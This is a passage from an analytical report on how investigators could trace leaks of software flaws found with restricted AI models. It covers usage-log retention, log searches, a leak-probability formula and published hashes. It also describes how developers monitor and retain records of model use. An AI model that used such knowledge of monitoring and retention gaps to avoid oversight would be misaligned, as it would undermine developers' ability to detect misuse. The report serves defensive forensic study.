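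This is easier to check for open-source software, whose developers usually work in public. Companies can also reveal a secret by accident. Jericho notes that Phoenix Technologies published its notice about a flaw called LogoFAIL on 28 November 2023, eight days before the agreed date, and later took it down. Anyone who saved the notice could have known about the flaw without help from another member.

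### How many AI-found flaws attackers use

Duplicate reports show what defenders find, while in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck looked for evidence of attacks. Garrity combined a personal record of Anthropic's disclosures with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which together contained 1,061 flaws that people had found with help from AI. Attackers were known to have used 14 of them, or 1.3%. For all software flaws, the number newly known to be under attack in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number newly published.

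Garrity also looked separately at the 23,019 findings Anthropic had announced. Of these, 126 had received entries in the public CVE list, and attackers were known to have used one of the 126. Garrity concluded that the danger from AI-found flaws had been real but modest so far, and warned that evidence of attacks often appears long after a flaw becomes public.

The 1.3% does not measure how often attackers find the same flaw independently, because most attackers may have learned of the 14 flaws by reading about them after publication. Garrity gives no dates for those 14, but reports that 23.43% of the 495 flaws VulnCheck newly recorded as under attack in the first half of 2026 had evidence of an attack on or before the day of publication. If the same share applied to the 14, attackers would have used about three of them that early.

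Even for those three, attackers might have found the flaw independently, received a leak or read a fix before the official announcement. The count also leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed and flaws that are still secret, which are the ones that matter most during an embargo.

### The attacks on Rejetto's file server

A flaw in Rejetto HTTP File Server, a web file-sharing program, shows how easily an investigator can misread a short delay before an attack. The flaw let an outsider pose as an administrator and take control of the server. VulnCheck's *Rejetto HFS < 3.2.1 Session Forgery via Predictable Signing Key* credits Zach Hanley of the security company Horizon3, together with Claude and Anthropic's researchers. Hanley used Mythos to find the flaw.

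The dates come from INCIBE's *CVE-2026-61500* (2026), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and two news reports, The Hacker News' *Attackers Target Rejetto HFS Flaw That Enables Admin Session Forgery and RCE* (2026) and The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit Rejetto HFS to Target Check Point Servers* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Rejetto releases a patch |
| 13 July | A public description of the flaw appears |
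| Late September | The researcher Alejandro Ramos publishes an exploit |
| 30 September | Horizon3 publishes its account of the flaw |
| 1 October | VulnCheck detects attempts to use the flaw |
| Late November | The security company GreyNoise describes a larger campaign that used it |
| 30 November | The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds it to its list of flaws under attack |

VulnCheck saw the first attempts one day after Horizon3's account. The description had already been public for 80 days, and Ramos had already published working code, so the one-day gap doesn't establish that the attackers relied on Horizon3's details or received them early. Eighty days is also the median time Garrity found between a flaw's publication and its appearance on VulnCheck's list of flaws under attack.

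The attackers therefore needed neither a leak nor a discovery of their own. VulnCheck's first sighting may not have been the first attempt, because attempts against other people's servers might have gone unnoticed. The activity it saw came from a single Chinese internet address probing decoy machines that VulnCheck runs in Japan and the United States, and VulnCheck described it as small-scale reconnaissance.

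The later campaign was more serious. GreyNoise found that attackers using AI-driven tools had taken over a Rejetto server and used it to relay attacks on servers that manage Check Point's security products. The attacks came months after the patch, so their use of the flaw is no reason to suspect a vetted user.

A leak could probably have mattered only for a very short time. On 15 July, two days after the description appeared, Horizon3 (2026) said that it had only had access to Mythos for a few days. If attackers had used the flaw during that period, an investigator would naturally have looked for a leak at Horizon3, Anthropic and Rejetto, but would still have had to ask whether someone else could have found the flaw.

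### Findings that only a restricted model can make

Bachmeyer's argument against embargoes concerns flaws that people can find with public models. The kernel's rule covers all flaws found with AI, including those found with restricted models. But if no public model could find a particular flaw, fewer outsiders could rediscover it, and an attack that used it would be better evidence of a leak.

Horizon3 gives some support for such an exception. It said in July that public models were very good at recognising unsafe code patterns, but that without an expert or well-designed supporting software, they could not reliably connect separate pieces of information to tell an ordinary bug from one an attacker could use. The Rejetto attack required such a connection, because it combined a weakness in how the server protected logins with an administrator feature that could run code. But Hanley is an expert,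 and nobody appears to have published a test of whether a public model could have found the same combination with Hanley's guidance.

Horizon3's own record also weakens the case. Earlier in 2026, its AI-assisted research found serious flaws in two widely used products, and attackers began exploiting both after they became public. Horizon3 announced those flaws before it had any from Mythos to publish. Stanislav Fort's tests at AISLE showed that cheap models, when shown the right function, could recognise one of the best-known flaws Mythos Preview had found. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's lead was less clear in finding flaws than in exploiting them.

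The exception may be stronger for a complicated exploit than for a single flaw. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities into one attack on a web browser. Many people might find one of the four, but someone working independently would be much less likely to combine the same four in the same way. A matching attack would therefore be suspicious even if its code were all new.

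Restricting access to a model does not prevent vetted users from finding the same flaw. Anthropic says that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for ways to take over a computer remotely and had a working exploit the next morning. If the model can do this for beginners, many approved organisations could independently make the same discovery.

A model's advantage would not last long either. Mythos Preview had a large lead on the V8 browser-engine test in May 2026, but by September GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards off, had overtaken it. The test measures how well models exploit flaws, where the gap had been larger than in finding them. If only a restricted model could find a flaw in April, a public model might therefore be able to find it before the software's developers had released a patch.

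A flaw's age is little help in judging how often others would find it. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found had gone unreported for 27 years, which suggests that people rarely noticed it, but for nearly all of that time nobody had an AI model that could look for it. An investigator would need to know how easy the flaw was to find with the tools that existed on the day of the attack.

A developer could partly measure how often others find the same flaw by running the public models available at the time on the same program, without hints, and counting how often they reported it. If they reported it in most runs, its appearance in an attack would be weak evidence of a leak. Independent discovery would seem less likely if they never reported it, though a skilled person or a private model might still have found it.

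The same question arose about cryptography in December 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses they had found. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency wanted both companies to pause this research and limit any further work to a small team in contact with the agency. On 5 December the companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which announced no pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings.

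The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. She argued that nobody can count on such discoveries staying in one country or a few laboratories. This prediction isn't based on a measured rate, and because the findings are restricted, it is hard for outsiders to tell how difficult they would be to repeat. If she is right, one of these weaknesses appearing elsewhere would become weaker evidence of a leak as more laboratories became able to find it.

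## What usage logs can establish

Even if outsiders are unlikely to have found a flaw themselves, an investigator still has to work out which vetted users knew about it. A usage log can help because the developer keeps it separately from the answer it describes. Suppose an engineer reads the model's report on the file-sharing server, then explains the flaw from memory to a friend in Polish. No detector will find a watermark in that conversation, but the log still records that the engineer's account received the finding.

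The log does not show whom the engineer told, and the attackers may have learned about the flaw from someone else.

### What developers keep

Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives the rules for the company's most capable models, including Mythos 5.2. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days and then deletes them automatically, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. The page does not allow zero data retention (where the developer stores no prompts or answers) anywhere customers can use these models. A temporary exception applies only to the Fable models, which are generally available, although some Mythos customers have an existing exemption.

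Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, written for business customers that previously had zero retention, states that staff cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

Anthropic introduced these rules to catch misuse that becomes visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slightly different attempts to get past a safeguard. A vetted user who asks Mythos to search a server for flaws is doing what Anthropic approved, so the session may never be flagged. If nobody suspects a leak within 30 days, as in the fictional case, the record may be deleted on schedule. Peter Williams sold exploit components for three years, and a 30-day log would have covered only the last month.

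By default, OpenAI keeps monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Some features also store conversations until the customer deletes them. Approved customers can have their content left out of the monitoring logs. OpenAI may still have account and usage data for these customers, which might show that an organisation used the model on a given day but not what it learned.

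Approval for Daybreak, OpenAI's security programme, does not include zero data retention. OpenAI requires any GPT-6 Cyber project with zero data retention to set up a system called Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the prompts and answers stay in storage the customer controls, and automated systems look for patterns of misuse across them. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert. The customer can read the full alert and decides whether to share any content for an investigation.

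Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, likewise announces a system that lets businesses keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic needs to review them. FIS, a financial technology company that takes part in Glasswing, is among the customers that plan to use the system.

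Under either system, an investigator may need help from the organisation under suspicion. The employer has good reason to search its records if one employee leaked a finding against its wishes, but managers who approved a leak also control the evidence.

### Searching by the flaw's cause

An investigator who has the attackers' exploit but no leaked report cannot search the logs for the report's wording. They can search for the flaw's cause: which program and function contain it, which check is missing and what an attacker gains. Analysts usually have to work this out anyway before anyone can repair the program. The search could then take four steps:

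1. Select the sessions in which someone used the model on that program or on a component inside it.
2. Find the answers that describe a flaw in the same function or in closely connected code.
3. Have a person or an AI model compare the cause given in each answer with the cause of the attack, whatever language or wording the answer uses.
4. If the log contains a proof of concept, run it on a copy of the program in which only the suspected fault has a repair. If the repair stops both this code and the attackers' exploit, the two probably rely on the same flaw.

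Searching the usage logs for the finding produces a list of the accounts that received it and the date each one did. This list is a first version of the access set. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's retention rules describe this kind of search.

Anthropic keeps suitable records of the flaws it finds itself. According to its *About this dashboard*, each record includes the project, the type of flaw, its location, the exact version of the code, a technical description and the steps to reproduce it. If a developer made a similar record whenever a vetted user received a finding, it could search these records by cause even after deleting the conversation. But the records would form a list of unpatched flaws in important software, and its theft would do far more damage than most single leaks.

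Some entries on Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of findings show why a search for matching words would fail. The title of one flaw places the error in `sanitizer_common_interceptors.inc`, a file from a testing tool that detects memory errors, but the mistake is in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program. A second report that named the faulty FreeRDP function might share almost no words with the first. Matching catalogue numbers is not much more reliable, because this one finding has two CVE entries.

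A search by cause can go wrong too. If the model explained how the login code works and the engineer then noticed the missing check unaided, the search would miss that conversation, because the log would contain the right function but no flaw. The search can also match a user who never read about the flaw, since a long answer may list 40 suspected flaws and the user may read only the first five. In the ExploitGym tests, agents given one flaw often attacked through another nearby, so a careful investigator would also search for flaws in neighbouring code. This would find more of the possible sources but also more innocent users.

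The logs also leave out many people who belong in the access set. When Anthropic finds a flaw itself, the people who know may include its own researchers, one of six outside firms that check its findings, and the program's maintainers. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws. It knew of no patch for the other 4,458, and at least one group outside the company knew about each of them. Tech Brew reported in May that Glasswing's partners may also tell other companies and the public what they find.

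### A formula for guilt

Panagiotis Papadimitriou and Hector Garcia-Molina, computer scientists at Stanford University, worked out how to score the members of an access set in *Data Leakage Detection* (2011). They imagined a company that gives records to several trusted recipients and later finds some of those records where they should not be. Applied to findings from a restricted model, their formula is

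Pr(user i leaked) = 1 − ∏ (1 − (1 − p)/|V|)

Here p is the chance that a finding got out through independent discovery, and |V| is the number of users who held it. The symbol ∏ denotes the product of one term for each leaked finding that user i held.

The chance that a particular finding leaked is 1 − p. The formula divides this equally among the finding's |V| holders, so the chance that user i, one of the holders, leaked it is (1 − p)/|V|, and the chance that user i did not is 1 − (1 − p)/|V|. Multiplying the "did not leak" chances for all the findings user i held gives the chance that user i leaked none of them, and subtracting that product from 1 gives the chance that user i leaked at least one.

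With p = 1/3, the results for a user who held every leaked finding are:

| Leaked findings | User is the only holder | Five holders of each | All 50 organisations hold each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

These numbers depend on several assumptions. Each finding must have come either from an outsider's own work or from exactly one holder, and every holder must be equally likely to have leaked it. How one finding got out must have no bearing on how the others did. The investigator must also know of every holder. If the log shows only one organisation with the finding, but that organisation had described it to four others by telephone, the investigator will calculate a score of 0.67 for it when the correct score is 0.13.

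The value of 1/3 is only an illustration. An investigator needs p to be the chance that a finding was discovered independently, given that it has already appeared outside, so p also depends on how common leaks are. It is therefore a different quantity from the share of Samba's security bugs that attract duplicate reports, which one maintainer's rough guess also puts at 1/3. Suppose outsiders independently find and use 1% of a model's findings within six weeks. If vetted users leak another 2%, about a third of the findings that turn up in attacks will be independent discoveries, so p is 1/3. If vetted users leak only 0.1%, p is about 0.91, and a sole holder's score falls from 0.67 to 0.09.

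Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina suggested estimating p by asking someone with the outsider's skills and resources to find the same data. An investigator could run a similar test today by using public models on the flawed program, but would still have to guess how often vetted users leak.

AI tools also undermine the assumption that findings get out independently of one another. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes searches in which Anthropic told each copy of the model to concentrate on a different file, partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. This suggests that copies of one model tend to find the same flaws unless someone assigns them different files. Different models with similar training may also find the same flaws, though probably less often.

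An outsider with a similar tool might therefore scan the file-sharing server and find three of its flaws in one night. In the extreme case, such an outsider finds either all three or none, so three findings are no stronger evidence than one. The sole holder's score then stays at 0.67, rather than the 0.96 the formula would give.

Leaks may be connected too, since someone who has sold one finding already has a buyer for the next. The formula doesn't account for this. Suppose each of three leaked findings had five holders, but only one user held all three. That user scores only 0.35, because the formula allows for a different person having leaked each finding. If the investigator had good reason to think that one person leaked all three, the user who held them all would be the only candidate.

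### Several leaks from one organisation

Suppose one of the 50 organisations in the fictional case leaks repeatedly, and each of the other 49 holds a random 10% of the model's findings. An innocent organisation has a 0.1 chance of holding the first leaked finding and a 0.001 chance of holding the first three. On average, about 0.05 innocent organisations would hold all three, so the leaker would usually be the only match.

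Permitted sharing changes this a great deal. If the organisations warn one another so often that each of them ends up with 60% of the findings, about 10.6 innocent ones will match the same three leaks:

| Leaked findings | Innocent matches if each holds 10% | Innocent matches if each holds 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 29.4 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 10.6 |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 0.30 |
| 14 | Almost 0 | 0.04 |

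The number falls back below 0.05 only after 14 leaks. Each extra leak may mean another attack on the people who use the software, so an investigator cannot simply wait for more data. A developer could keep the overlap small by giving organisations different findings, but this would hurt defenders.

The table also assumes that holdings are random and that every finding on the list leaked. Organisations that search the same popular software will have far more findings in common than chance predicts. Independent discovery can also clear the guilty organisation. With p at 1/3 and holdings at 10%, the leaker has about a 0.7 chance of holding any given finding from the attacks. This combines a 2/3 chance that it leaked the finding with a small chance that someone else discovered the finding independently and the leaker happens to hold it too. The leaker would hold all three findings only about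 34% of the time, so an investigator who ruled out every organisation with a missing finding would rule out the leaker in about two cases out of three.

Counting matches is safer than requiring a complete set. With 14 findings and holdings at 60%, the leaker would hold about 12 on average and an innocent organisation about eight. But about two of the 49 innocent organisations would also hold 12 or more by chance. Even after 14 attacks, the investigator could easily have three suspects and no way to choose between them from the logs.

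### What a published hash proves

When a developer publishes the hash of a file that describes a flaw and releases the file later, anyone can compute the file's hash and compare it with the published one. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A match therefore shows that the file existed when the hash was published, and in practice that the developer had it.

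When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues published hashes of files on the vulnerabilities and exploits they mentioned but could not describe. They promised to release each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. Until then, they acknowledge, a hash proves nothing about the file's contents, and the file could even be empty.

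A hash also hides only what outsiders cannot guess. The core of the fictional insight was a function and a type of flaw, with about 4.2 million possible combinations (22 bits). If the developer hashed only those two facts in a standard format, an outsider with an ordinary computer could find the flaw within seconds or minutes by trying every combination. Anthropic's files also contain a full description and a hash of the proof of concept, which an outsider would have almost no chance of guessing.

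In May, Anthropic moved from a short list of hashes to a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer about a flaw, its entry shows only the hash and a date. After the report, the entry also shows the severity and the date of discovery. The project's name and the type of flaw appear once the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the hash stays in the ledger with a label.

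Anthropic notes that the ledger's "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Coopersmith (2026) described the dashboard as new in a 23 May message to the oss-security list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Outsiders therefore have only Anthropic's word for a date before late May, unless the company had already published a hash of the same file in April. For a later entry, a copy of the page that an outsider saved at the time would be better evidence than the listed date.

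VulnCheck called the ledger a meaningful first step but said the real test would come when 168 findings reached their 90-day deadline. By November Anthropic had published details of many findings, so outsiders can now check those against their hashes. In a separate post, VulnCheck pointed out that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while the ledger showed only 202 as fixed. The discrepancy does not affect the check on any one hash, but it is a reason not to treat the ledger as a complete list.

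Suppose the developer in the fictional case had published, a month before the attack, a hash of a file describing the file-sharing flaw. Releasing the file afterwards would show that the developer knew of the flaw before the attack, so a leak was possible. It would not show whether the attackers learned of the flaw from the developer or its users, whether anyone else had found it earlier, or which vetted users had received it. A missing hash would also prove little, because Anthropic's ledger covers flaws that the company has reported or plans to report, and a vetted user may find others in a private session.

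Hashes may be more useful to someone under suspicion. If an outside researcher had published a hash of a file describing the flaw before any vetted user received the flaw from the model, releasing the file would be strong evidence of independent discovery. An engineer at a vetted organisation who had found the flaw by hand the year before, and published a hash then, could show in the same way that the knowledge did not come from the model, but the hash would not show whether the engineer had sold it.

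### From an account to a person

A log entry identifies an account, but someone other than its owner may have been using it. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen customer credentials. Several people can also legitimately share an account. OpenAI grants API access to Daybreak by project, so the record may lead to a team rather than one person. GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved network addresses, which makes a stolen key harder to use elsewhere but does not distinguish between colleagues in the same office.

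An investigator who is certain which organisation a leak came from is still far from identifying the leaker. If 25 approved users there had all seen the finding, each would have a 4% chance of being the leaker before the investigator learned anything else about them. That chance would be even lower if colleagues had heard about the finding in a meeting, and no log of the model's use would include those colleagues.

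Permitted sharing leaves a similar gap between organisations, because the developer's log does not show whom a vetted organisation told. The organisation could partly fill this gap by keeping its own list of names and dates, though the list would probably miss casual remarks.

Logs are better at ruling out a source than at proving one. As with MAPP's notices, a session that came after the attack cannot have been its source. The organisation could still be the source, because someone there may have used the model earlier in an unlogged session or heard about the flaw from a partner. When some customers' logs are not kept and other records have expired, an account's absence from the results is weak evidence that it was not the source.

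The developer still has good reason to investigate an organisation in the access set. It can ask the organisation to preserve its records, list everyone it told and check whether anyone had stolen its credentials. It should act quickly, because opening a safety investigation lets Anthropic keep data it would otherwise delete after 30 days. These steps do little harm to an innocent organisation.

Naming or dismissing a person requires much more evidence, or an innocent colleague may be blamed, as happened at Trenchant. Even when someone has only described a flaw aloud, an investigator needs evidence that connects that person with the recipient, such as a message, a payment, a witness or a confession. The usage log can then help test that evidence, for example by showing whether the suspect's account had received the finding before the broker paid.
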